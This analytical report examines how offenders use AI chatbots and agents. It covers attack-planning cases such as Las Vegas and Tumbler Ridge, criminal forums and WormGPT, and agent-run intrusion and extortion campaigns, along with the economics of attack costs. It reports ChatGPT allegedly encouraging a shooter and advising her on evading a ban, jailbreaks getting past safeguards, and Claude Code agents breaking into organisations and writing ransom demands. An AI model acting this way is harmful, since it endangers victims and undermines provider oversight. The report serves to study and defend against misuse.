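Police and court records can show what real offenders asked, though they rarely show whether the answers made a difference.

On 1 January 2025 a soldier in the US Army's special forces shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, just before the vehicle exploded. MPR News' *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025) reports that seven people had minor injuries and the hotel was almost undamaged. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* adds that he wanted to know where to buy fireworks and how to get a phone without identifying himself.

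The sheriff called this use of AI a "game-changer" and said it was the first U.S. case he knew of in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had only provided already public information (Catalini, 2025, *Man who exploded Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas*).

The evidence that police released favors OpenAI's side of this argument. Most of the questions were about shopping and the law, and the man had served twice in Afghanistan, so he was not new to weapons. Investigators didn't know what had set off the explosion, but thought it might have been the flash from his gun. ChatGPT probably saved him some time. However, police were still examining his devices when they gave this account.

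A 25-year-old man blew up a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025, killing himself and injuring others. He had asked an AI chat application about making powerful explosions, according to records described in the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. Prosecutors did not name the application, so it is unclear whether the model was open-weight or closed, or what safeguards it had.

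The bomber's resources apart from the chatbot are much clearer. Prosecutors alleged that an accomplice supplied about 270 pounds of a chemical used in explosives, most of it months before the attack, and stayed with the bomber for two weeks while the two experimented in a garage. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that the accomplice had been buying the chemical since October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. At the accomplice's home, investigators found handwritten notes that included a recipe similar to the one used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The bomber asked the chatbot his questions three days before the accomplice arrived, so the answers may have influenced the experiments. But the bomber also had materials, a partner, practice and an older recipe, so it's hard to see the chatbot as decisive.

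In Finland, a 16-year-old stabbed three girls at his school the same month. He had spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. A knife attack requires almost no technical knowledge, so any influence the chatbot had was presumably on his ideas and planning.

The best-documented case is a February 2026 attack in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. An 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother, then attacked a secondary school. She killed eight people in all and wounded 27 before killing herself. Survivors, victims' relatives and the provincial government are suing OpenAI, and a court filing in December quoted her conversations with ChatGPT at length.

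In the filing described by ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT discussed the shooter's violent fantasies with her for more than a year, advised her on firearms, helped with a homemade gun part and, on the day of the attack, answered a question about its timing. NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs count more than 100 questions about explosives and weapon modifications in the last eight months. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the US Constitution protects users' right to receive information.

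The plaintiffs chose the quotations, and no court has yet ruled on what they prove. Some of the information was surely available elsewhere. Police had also once temporarily removed guns from the home. ChatGPT may not have been the attacker's only adviser. US prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy, alleging that she chatted with the attacker for months, gave advice and agreed to livestream the attack. But ChatGPT's alleged help was far more specific in this case than in Las Vegas. Someone searching the web can easily find pages on firearms, but not one that diagnoses a fault in their own homemade part.

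Other cases give less evidence about uplift. The man suspected of a shooting at Florida State University allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT, according to an article republished by the House Homeland Security Committee, and Florida's attorney general is investigating OpenAI. At the trial over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, jurors heard that the defendant had asked ChatGPT for pictures of a burning city months before he allegedly started the blaze. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect's Vision of Burning City* (2026) reports that he cursed at the chatbot when it objected that the scenes were too violent. The pictures would not have helped anyone start a fire, so the exchange is at most evidence about his state of mind.

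The only model named in these accounts is ChatGPT, which is closed. The closest thing to a case involving an unrestricted model is a claim reported by Michigan Public. A participant in a chat room for Islamic State supporters said he had used an "uncensored" AI to research how much explosive it would take to destroy Trump Tower. There is no sign that he did anything more.

Attackers may also use unrestricted models, even though ChatGPT turns up most often in the known cases. ChatGPT is so popular that we would expect this even if attackers chose their chatbots at random. Its provider also keeps records that investigators can request, while a conversation with a model on a private computer may exist only on that computer. The cases show that a person can plan an attack with a mainstream chatbot, and that several people didn't bother to look for anything more private.

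### Encouragement as a separate harm

Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, worries more about the companionship a chatbot provides than about the information. He has seen unrestricted models cheerfully praise a bomb plot, and he fears how this could affect someone with no other social connections. Such a person might have dark thoughts but no firm intention to act, and a model that praises every idea could lead them closer to violence.

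This harm would not appear in a normal test of uplift. In the formula for yearly harm, technical advice mainly raises the chance that an attempt succeeds, while encouragement raises the number of people who try. Researchers can't encourage isolated people to commit murder and count how many do it. They can test how often a model approves of a violent plan, but not how many listeners would act on that approval.

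Philipp Emanuel Weidmann sees much less that is new here. He developed Heretic, a program that removes safeguards from open-weight models, and he defends public access to unrestricted models. He considers an AI model a system for processing and retrieving information, much like a search engine, and thinks criminals use it because it is a tool.

His comparison fits Las Vegas well, because a search engine could have answered most of the questions that police described, and few people would blame it for that. It fits Tumbler Ridge badly, if the quotations are representative. According to the plaintiffs, ChatGPT wrote that the attacker would be "infamous" and "worshipped" if she killed enough people, and described the admirers she would have. A search engine might have led her to a page that glorified earlier killers, but it would not have written one about her.

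A better objection to Hunter is that people already encourage one another. The Palm Springs bomber and his alleged accomplice met in online forums through a shared belief that humans should not exist. The attacker in Tumbler Ridge allegedly had a human confidante too, who agreed not to call the police. But such confidantes are hard to find, because most people would be horrified by a plan for a massacre. A chatbot is available at any hour, and an agreeable one can keep approving for months. That makes encouragement easier to get, although these cases can't show whether it led anyone to kill who otherwise would not have.

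Restricted models can also encourage users. ChatGPT had safeguards throughout this period, yet OpenAI still had to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o. Refusal training teaches a model to turn down certain requests, but not necessarily to disagree with a user who is talking himself into violence. A restricted model might therefore flatter users more than an unrestricted one does. The Palisades evidence, though only one case, suggests that a chatbot's disapproval may simply annoy the user.

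### What providers can do, and how well they do it

The provider of a closed model can notice a dangerous user, ban him and report him to the police. The Tumbler Ridge case shows how each step can fall short.

In June 2025, eight months before the attack, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the teenager's account for planning gun violence, and the company closed it. She opened another account on the same device and carried on. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT congratulated her on getting round the ban and advised her on avoiding another one. They also allege that OpenAI's investigators urged the company to tell the Canadian police and that its leaders refused. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised in April 2026 for the failure to alert the police.

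A report to the police might well have helped. She had told ChatGPT that she was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, and local officers already knew her from several visits over her mental health. They would have had reason to take a warning seriously and to check again for guns.

Plans for violence are much easier to recognize in a user's messages after an attack, because most people who write about violence never commit any. Suppose a hypothetical service has 500 million users, 50 of whom are planning an attack. A filter that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users would flag 45 planners and about 50,000 innocent people. Only about one in 1,100 flagged users would be planning an attack. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each, the work would take more than 8,000 hours. At OpenAI, a tiny group has to go through millions of messages and can't keep up, according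 to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

OpenAI has since become more active. It made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 and plans to publish regular figures from early 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Rijo points out that the company gave no baseline. To judge whether 200 is too many or too few, we would want to know how many users its systems flagged and how many of the referrals led police to a genuine threat.

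ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such conversations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Teenagers will no longer get practical details about weapons, even if they show no violent intent. Ending conversations seems a more promising way to prevent encouragement than withholding details, because it cuts off the chatbot's approval as well as the information. But it could also cut off someone who is writing a crime novel or needs to talk about violence they have suffered.

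Reporting users to the police also intrudes on their privacy. Anthropic has filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to its staff and offices, five of them over threats users made in conversations with Claude. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) found in police records that the company handed over identifying information about those users even when its security staff doubted that the threats were credible. Companies will send police to many harmless people if they report every angry remark, but they will miss people like the attacker in Tumbler Ridge if they wait until they are nearly certain.

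A model that runs on the user's own computer has no provider to make this choice. Stricter monitoring of closed models could push some careful offenders towards local ones, though the attacker in Tumbler Ridge went back to the service that had banned her.

The police then have to rely on the traces a planned attack leaves outside the computer, such as purchases, test explosions, and remarks to friends and relatives. In Palm Springs, the alleged accomplice bought an explosive ingredient online for two and a half years, and the bomber's relatives knew the two men were running experiments in the garage. According to the authorities, the family never raised concerns with officials.

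## What criminal forums show about the use of AI

On underground forums, criminals ask for help, argue about methods, and sell tools and stolen data, mostly under false names. Several research teams have read large numbers of these conversations, which reveal things about ordinary offenders that experiments and court cases can't.

### WormGPT and the market for criminal chatbots

WormGPT, which appeared in 2023, was one of the first chatbots sold specifically for crime. Its creator, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, advertised it on the English-language site HackForums as a way to do "all sorts of illegal stuff", according to Krebs on Security (2023), a news site about cybercrime. Licences cost €500 to €5,000, and he claimed about 200 paying customers. WormGPT ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model. He admitted it was no different from other uncensored models, or from ChatGPT with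 a jailbreak (a trick that gets a restricted model to answer requests it would normally refuse). By August he was blocking requests about murder, financial crime and ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files until they pay. He later closed the project and blamed the press.

The market for criminal AI services was small. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) traced 84 payments to WormGPT between July and September 2023, totalling $28,325, or about $337 each. The researchers found 14 such services on underground markets that year, most of them priced between $65 and $199 a month. They paid for access to WormGPT and two competitors, FraudGPT and BlackHatGPT, and received nothing. Of the nine services they managed to try, only four still worked in March 2024. Three of the others had stopped working because OpenAI retired the closed models they depended on.

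Others have since reused the WormGPT name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a "WormGPT 4" on sale from September 2025 for $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access. Unit 42 treats such products as proof that cybercrime no longer requires much skill. But the product's channel on the messaging app Telegram had only 571 subscribers, some of whom were presumably security researchers. Many more people have probably tried something called WormGPT. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions a breach that exposed the data of about 19,000 WormGPT users. It is unclear how many of them committed a crime with it.

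### How forum members use AI

The largest study of what forum members do with AI is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026). They used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of underground forums and chat channels. They searched it for AI-related words and kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025.

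Two researchers then read 3,203 of these threads closely. They drew 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics that a computer had sorted the threads into. An open-weight model running on their own machines picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to concern coding with AI. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. Reading only the threads the model picked would have exaggerated how much the forums focused on coding. The random threads showed many other uses that were more common.

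Hughes and colleagues compared what they read with two imagined futures. Cybercrime today is an industry of specialists, in which one group breaks into computers, another rents out infected machines, and others move the money. In the first future, the "Stand-Alone Complex", AI agents take over most of these jobs, and one person can buy and run software that does the work of a whole gang. The name comes from the science-fiction series *Ghost in the Shell*. The second future, "Vibercrime", is named after vibe coding, which means describing a program in plain language and having a model write it. In this future, AI saves skilled criminals some time and helps more beginners get started, but the specialists and their ways of making money stay much the same.

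The findings were closer to Vibercrime, though even the predicted wave of capable beginners was missing. People had adopted AI mainly for schemes that earn very little per attempt, such as filling websites with text to attract search traffic and advertising money, running social media bots, writing cheap e-books, and keeping up conversations in romance scams. One seller offered AI-made nude pictures of any woman for a dollar each. Most of these schemes were already heavily automated, so AI mostly raised the number of attempts per offender in the formula for yearly harm.

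More attempts did not reliably bring in more money. Website owners complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors. Some romance scammers thought lonely people now went straight to chatbots for affection, and that the rest had become suspicious of anything automated. One forum member advised another, who was working with a real woman, to stress that she was real and charge more.

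Novices gained little from AI in hacking itself. Code from a model often fails at first, and a beginner can't tell which part is broken or what to ask for next. An earlier forum study by the security company Sophos also found that unskilled members often couldn't understand the errors in code a model had written for them. Beginners seldom need new code, since they can get ready-made scripts cheaply or for free. Experienced programmers did save time, mainly on routine work and often in their legal day jobs. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone on the forums using a model to discover a new vulnerability, and no serious malware for sale with a language model built in.

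They also argue that people learn crime socially. Newcomers want friends, status and a community as well as technical knowledge. One member objected to AI-written posts because he came to the forum for human company. The long threads about criminal chatbots were mostly entertainment, with members speculating about the future and showing off rude answers. Even a chatbot that explains everything can replace only part of what a forum gives a beginner. This seems right for teenagers who want to be hackers, but less so for someone who only wants money or revenge.

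Safeguards on closed models seem to have helped limit misuse. From late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and stopped working within days. Some turned to open-weight models, on which a jailbreak keeps working, but found them slower and much less useful. The study's finding about open-weight models may become outdated soonest, because it depends on those models staying well behind closed ones.

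Hughes and colleagues later added threads from 2026, up to 10 July, and read 575 of them. By then, forum members had taken up Anthropic's Claude for coding about as eagerly as legitimate programmers had. Beginners still struggled, and a typical complaint came from people who had finished a program with AI but couldn't make money from it. The researchers found no evidence of major disruption to hacking up to mid-2026, and their advice to governments and companies is "don't panic".

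The evidence for 2026 is thinner than for the earlier years, because 575 threads are not many for the period in which the tools improved most. The model selected 548 of them, so at most 27 came only from the other samples, and Hughes and colleagues warn that the model's selection is misleading on its own. The selection is biased towards coding, but that bias is unlikely to explain why they found so little serious hacking.

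### AI at six stages of fraud

Dread is a forum on the anonymous Tor network with a separate community for each subject, like Reddit. For *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments written in nine of these communities between February 2018 and January 2026. They assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud and searched for 32 terms related to AI, such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake".

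| Stage | What people discuss | Posts and comments | Number that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools and malware | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen card details and personal data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Methods of fraud | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity forgery | Fake documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Carrying out the fraud against banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
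| Extraction | Laundering and cashing out | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

AI was almost absent from the last two stages, with 8 mentions out of 1,102. This fits the profit model for phishing, in which cashing out is most of the work once emails are cheap to produce.

The contrast is real but smaller than "8 out of 1,102" suggests, because few people post about the last two stages, execution and extraction. If AI came up there as often as on the forum as a whole, we would expect about 52 mentions. The hacking community raises that average, and at the rate of the other three stages we would expect about 25. AI is therefore three to six times rarer in the last two stages than expected, though this comparison rests on only eight mentions. Sundriyal and colleagues also treat the dates as meaningful, since the first mention in execution came 18 months after ChatGPT's release and the first in extraction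 came 27 months after. With only three mentions in execution and five in extraction, those dates could easily be due to chance.

Their claim that AI "saturates" the communities concerned with knowledge is too strong, since about 99 in 100 posts and comments in the hacking community didn't mention AI. Counting words can also overstate or understate use, because somebody can discuss ChatGPT without using it, or use it every day without mentioning it.

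The Dread data are also relevant to the idea of a "crime gang in a box", meaning AI that lets one person run a whole fraud. Of 50,761 accounts, 72% posted about only one stage, and just 89 posted about all of the last three stages and at least one of the first three. If such AI came into use, this small group might grow, but people whose agents handled the laundering would have less reason to ask about it and might not appear in the data at all.

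### How much silence proves

Both studies rely on posts that outsiders can read, but professional gangs often use closed groups. Someone working alone with a local model needs no supplier or accomplice, and if his method works, he has good reason not to post about it. In *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*, Palmer (2026) reports on a more recent Sophos analysis that found forum members divided over AI. The researchers suspected that some offenders were experimenting without posting about it. Documented intrusions by AI agents show that at least a few people had done more with AI than the forum posts suggest. Most of the data in both studies also predates the strongest open-weight models, and both datasets end before the wave of software vulnerabilities in October 2026.

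Hughes and colleagues accept that some people may have found good uses for AI and kept them private, but argue that useful criminal tools normally create a visible market. When hacking tools were hard to use, people began selling help with them, and later sold the whole job as a service. Selling a method earns money and prestige, and AI is fashionable enough that anyone with a working product would want to advertise it. The researchers would therefore expect to see guides, services or at least imitators, even if the inventor of a method said nothing.

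Finding no sign of a major discovery on open forums is stronger evidence that none exists if such discoveries usually surface there. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that criminals have or haven't found a way to transform hacking with AI. If such a discovery would show up on open forums 80% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability that they have made one from 50% to 17%. If it would show up only 30% of the time, the probability falls to 41%.

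The figure is probably high for anything complicated, because buyers would need help setting it up and maintaining it. It is lower for ordinary AI products, which work without a criminal middleman. For example, Hughes and colleagues report that forum members who asked for bots that could browse websites like a human were generally told to use the mainstream companies' agents, so no market for such bots developed. A capable open-weight model could have the same effect, because sellers can't charge much for something anyone can download.

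Discussion of a method can decline because the method works. In the CrimeBB data, discussion of writing articles with AI peaked early and then declined steadily, which Hughes and colleagues think may have happened because the methods had begun to work. They saw no such peak in discussion of using AI to break into computers, which is better evidence that this use has not caught on than a low count alone.

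There are now some signs of the market they were looking for. Pogorelec describes research by the security company Bitsight, which studied 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. A seller on a restricted forum was offering an AI agent that searches other people's systems for weaknesses using stolen access to closed models. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines. Bitsight could not verify this, and the claim is somewhat doubtful because people on such forums regularly sell criminal chatbots that they never deliver. Over the same months, discussion of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply, and members of Russian- and Chinese-language forums ranked models by how readily they complied. Mentions of branded criminal chatbots like WormGPT fell by 8.7%. Skilled criminals seem to be moving to general models that they can run themselves, and this use is harder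 to observe from a forum.

The amount of talk is a poor measure of crime. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49% in Bitsight's data, but this seems to be partly because police had closed some sites and criminals had moved to private channels. *AI-driven cybercrime moves into operational mainstream* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the security company Flashpoint counted more than 22 million illicit discussions involving criminal AI toolkits. That is equivalent to more than a fifth of all the posts in CrimeBB. Hughes and colleagues, who counted threads grouped by topic, never found more than 100 a month on any of their AI topics. Flashpoint must be counting something much broader, perhaps including repeated advertisements.

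Prices may be a better guide to AI use than forum discussions, since they can change even when the people using AI don't mention it. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the price of fake nude images as a measure of how well safeguards work, because the service would soon become worthless if anyone could make the images with a free tool. In the threads from 2026, many forum members who sell software services reported falling prices and less freelance work. Some of their customers may be writing their own code with AI, although legitimate programmers have the same complaint. The researchers worry that programmers who lose their jobs will turn to fraud and cybercrime, which would add skilled offenders even if AI never taught novices to hack.

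## One person, many victims: extortion and intrusion with AI agents

Some offenders have gone well beyond what people discuss on open forums. They use AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps and little human direction. An agent can try to break into a system itself. If something fails, it can read an error message that would stump a beginner and try something else.

### The 2025 extortion campaign

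Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the best-known case. In about a month, one criminal used Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on Anthropic's closed-weight model Claude, to break into organisations, steal their data and threaten to publish it unless they paid. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, government bodies, emergency services and religious institutions.

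The agent did work that would normally take several specialists. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, helped the operator break into networks and move through them, wrote and disguised malicious software, and sorted the stolen files. It used each victim's financial records to work out how much to demand, then wrote a ransom note that mentioned the victim's finances, staff numbers and regulators. It also drafted "profit plans" that compared ways of making money from a theft, such as extorting the organisation, selling the data or blackmailing people named in it. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic's summary says some were higher.

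The operator decided what kind of crime to commit and wrote standing instructions for the agent. The instructions included a cover story that made the work sound legitimate. They also specified preferred methods, so the operator was probably not a beginner. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Anthropic's own report suggests that the operator and the agent worked together more closely than that. According to the report, the agent chose which data to steal, but it also assisted the operator in real time and offered new techniques when earlier ones failed. Presumably a human still had to collect and launder any payments.

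Anthropic does not explain how it first noticed the campaign. It banned the accounts, shared technical traces with partners and began building a classifier, a program that recognises this kind of activity. Since the classifier came afterwards, the company's normal monitoring presumably did not catch the campaign early. Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the 17 organisations paid, and there is no public evidence that any did. If all of them had paid the lowest demand, the operator would have made about $1.3 million.

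### A wider and shallower campaign

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking offender got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, and its settings can reveal passwords and the layout of the network. Some organisations owned several of the firewalls, so there were fewer victims than firewalls. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, attributes the campaign to one person or a small group, probably seeking money.

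The offender got in through firewall login pages that the owners had left open to the internet and protected only with weak passwords, and did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls themselves. AI wrote the plans and so many small programs that an investigator would normally suspect a well-funded team of developers. But the offender could not adapt when a network differed from the plan. The campaign's notes record repeated failures against systems that had received security updates, after which the offender moved on to easier targets.

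The offender did real damage by attacking easy targets, copying the complete database of login credentials at several organisations. The offender also targeted backup servers, as criminals often do before deploying ransomware, but AWS reports no ransomware in this campaign. AWS discovered the operation because the offender had left attack plans, victims' data and source code on a publicly accessible server.

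AWS says that the offender used at least two commercial AI services but doesn't name them. The services may have used closed or open-weight models, since companies sell access to both.

### Cases from later in 2026

An offender with little skill breached at least 14 companies, mostly using Claude Opus 4.5 and to a lesser extent OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, both closed models. He ran the agents on a server he had hijacked, and its owner recovered the logs. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, by the malware research group OALABS, analyses more than 1,000 of the logged sessions, which contain only ten recorded policy violations across both models. The offender claimed to be doing authorised security testing, which involves nearly the same work as a real attack. OALABS doubts that even humans can reliably tell the two apart, and warns that stricter refusals would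 mainly hinder honest testers.

The offender also had Claude rank the companies by the likely ransom value of their data, in a document titled "Goldmine". Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that his instructions were often vague and that Claude filled in the gaps. There was no sign that he made any money, and he revealed his own identity.

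A Russian-speaking ransomware group called Aur0ra ran an agent inside ten networks between 8 April and 21 May. OODA Loop's *Ransomware operator ran Cursor Agent inside ten victim networks* reports that the group used Claude Sonnet 4.5 through the coding tool Cursor, and that at least seven breaches are confirmed. Here too, investigators worked from infrastructure the offenders had left exposed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several people the company suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. They seemed to work separately, each with their own tools. One broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In these and other recent cases, humans still picked the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

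The most automated case came in October. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen exposed installations of an open-source agent platform that criminals were using, and could watch the agents at work. The most active user, a Chinese-speaking hacker, gave instructions of fewer than 100 characters and had the agents attack shopping websites in four countries. In about three weeks, they tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded with those of over 100 companies. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), the Reuters investigation carried by Claims Journal, reports Fagerland's estimate that the computing cost roughly $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in.

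The extent of the harm is less clear. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. The appliance maker SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information, and the farm equipment maker Deere saw no sign of access to sensitive data. But another user of the same platform stole a large collection of credit card data.

| Campaign | People | Known victims | Duration | Outcome | Model |
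|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | One | At least 17 organisations, potentially | About a month | Stolen data and ransom demands, no reported payment | Closed |
| Firewalls | One or a few | Over 600 devices | 11 January to 18 February 2026 | Stolen credentials, no reported ransomware | Unnamed commercial services |
| Hijacked server | One | At least 14 companies | Under way by February 2026 | Stolen data, no sign of income | Closed |
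| Aur0ra | A group | At least 7 companies | 8 April to 21 May 2026 | Intrusions and stolen credentials | Closed |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Several | About 200 customers of one provider, among others | Between December 2025 and August 2026 | Stolen data and extortion | Closed |
| Shopping websites | One | Over 100 companies | About three weeks from 25 September 2026 | Unclear how much data was stolen | Apparently DeepSeek (open-weight) and Claude Code |

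Only the last campaign clearly involved an open-weight model. Claude Code can also run other companies' models, so DeepSeek may have done more of the work than the mix of tools suggests. But the hacker seems to have paid for DeepSeek by volume. If so, it was running on a company's servers, where somebody could have monitored it.

### How representative these cases are

Companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its 2026 examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found, and security companies have an interest in making threats look serious. The cases are good evidence of what a small number of people can do with agents, but not of how many people are doing it.

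They also overrepresent careless offenders. In four of the six campaigns, investigators learned what had happened from files or activity that the offender had left visible to outsiders, so someone who secured their server properly would probably not be in the table.

The same problem affects the comparison between closed and open-weight models, because Anthropic can see only misuse of its own models. Cisco Talos, a security research group, avoided it by collecting AI logs that criminals had accidentally exposed. It found that offenders of all skill levels mostly used closed models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). But many of the logs came from tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which people mostly use with closed models, so the logs don't show how many criminals ran a model privately.

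### Labour as a limit on crime

Each successful break-in in the shopping campaign took the agents about 23 hours. A person working at that pace for 40 hours a week would need more than a year to complete 100 break-ins, not counting time spent on the 1,100 failures. Helpers would speed this up, but they would want a share of the money and might talk to the police. Many people and small businesses have been safe mainly because nobody had the time to attack them.

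Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, explains how the work involved in a scam shapes the story scammers tell. Sending the first email takes almost no effort, but the scammer has to conduct a long correspondence with everyone who replies, and he wastes his time on anyone who becomes suspicious halfway through. An absurd story about a Nigerian fortune reduces this waste because many people immediately recognise it as fraud and don't reply. The scammer gets fewer replies than he would by naming another country, but they come from the most gullible people.

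Herley puts this into a simple model. An attack on someone who will never pay costs the offender C, and an attack on someone who will pay brings a net gain of G. If d is the share of people who would pay, the average profit from attacking everyone is:

Profit per person = d × G − (1 − d) × C

This is positive only if d is greater than C / (G + C). If one person in 100 would pay, the gain from a success must be more than 99 times the cost of a failure. For spam, where C is almost zero, the attack is profitable even if only a tiny share of people would pay.

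When attacking everyone would lose money, the offender has to guess who is likely to pay and attack only them. In one of Herley's examples, where the gain from a victim is nine times the cost of an attack, the share of people who would pay falls tenfold, from 10% to 1%, but the number of victims falls by a factor of 24. The drop is larger because the offender has to be much choosier, and so also passes over most of the people who would have paid.

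A lone attacker may run out of money before he finds a victim. If each attack costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds on average, he has a 37% chance of failing in all of his first 1,000 attempts. He would then have spent $20,000 without being able to tell whether he was unlucky or the scheme was hopeless. With an agent that costs about $4 per attempt, as in the shopping campaign, the same 1,000 failures would cost about $4,000.

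Some offenders pay even less because they run their agents on other people's AI accounts or computers. The offender in the OALABS case had taken over a software developer's copy of Claude. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent built to run entirely on hijacked models, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Its owners pay almost nothing for the computing behind each additional attack, as with spam.

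If AI can also handle the correspondence, a scammer has less reason to put sceptics off, because conversations that lead nowhere no longer take up the scammer's time. Herley's model would then predict more believable opening messages.

### Attacks tailored to each victim

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue that language models could make it profitable to tailor extortion to each victim. They define an attack's value as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and developing a way to exploit it. Ransomware does well on this measure because almost everyone wants their files back, but some victims have backups, and others might pay far more to keep a secret.

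Carlini and colleagues tested whether a model could find such secrets in half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's messages and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. It correctly identified a man who was having an affair with a coworker. He discussed groceries with one woman and arranged secret meetings with another, a connection that a keyword search would be unlikely to make.

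The search cost several thousand dollars, or more than $20 per employee, and extortion over the one reported affair might not have produced any money. The emails have also been public for two decades, so Claude's training data may have included them or discussions of them. In a test without this weakness, an open-weight model and Claude together searched one researcher's own 540 photos and found relatives' identities and addresses, as well as medical information from a scanned invoice.

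Carlini and colleagues also looked for flaws in software that few people use. Criminals and researchers tend to ignore such programs because studying one takes about as much work whether it has a thousand users or a million. Claude 3.7 Sonnet examined 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each, at a total cost of $270. It reported 54 flaws, of which 19 were real and three were serious. Carlini and colleagues considered $90 per serious flaw, plus the human work of checking the reports, too expensive for criminals at the time. They expected that to change because one small model was already better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4 had been, at less than a hundredth of the price.

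The 2025 extortion campaign put the idea into practice, with a separate demand and set of threats for each victim. Attackers can tailor extortion without using AI to break in. FulcrumSec, a group that claims 25 victims, breaks in with simple methods, such as using exposed passwords. It then uses AI to analyse the stolen data and put more pressure on victims in negotiations, according to Lawfare.

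### When a small business becomes worth attacking

Figures from the shopping campaign can help show how much a falling cost changes which targets an offender chooses. Suppose an offender tries 1,200 businesses, gets into 100 and receives a ransom from ten. The number of businesses tried, the number breached and the agent's $5,000 cost roughly match the real campaign. The ten payments and everything else are invented.

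A person doing the hacking would spend 20 hours on each business. At $25 an hour, the 1,200 attempts would cost $600,000 in labour, or about 12 years of full-time work. Reading files and negotiating would take another five hours for each of the 100 break-ins, adding $12,500 in total. An agent could do this follow-up work for $5 per victim.

| Who does the work | Breaking in | Follow-up | Total cost | Average ransom needed to break even |
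|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person does everything | $600,000 | $12,500 | $612,500 | $61,250 |
| An agent breaks in, a person follows up | $5,000 | $12,500 | $17,500 | $1,750 |
| An agent does everything | $5,000 | $500 | $5,500 | $550 |

A dental practice or small shop that could pay at most $5,000 is not worth attacking by hand. Ten such ransoms would bring in $50,000, but the offender would still lose more than half a million dollars. If an agent does the hacking, the same ten ransoms yield a profit of $32,500. Large companies were already worth attacking at the old cost, so the lower cost matters most for small businesses, which often have nobody responsible for security.

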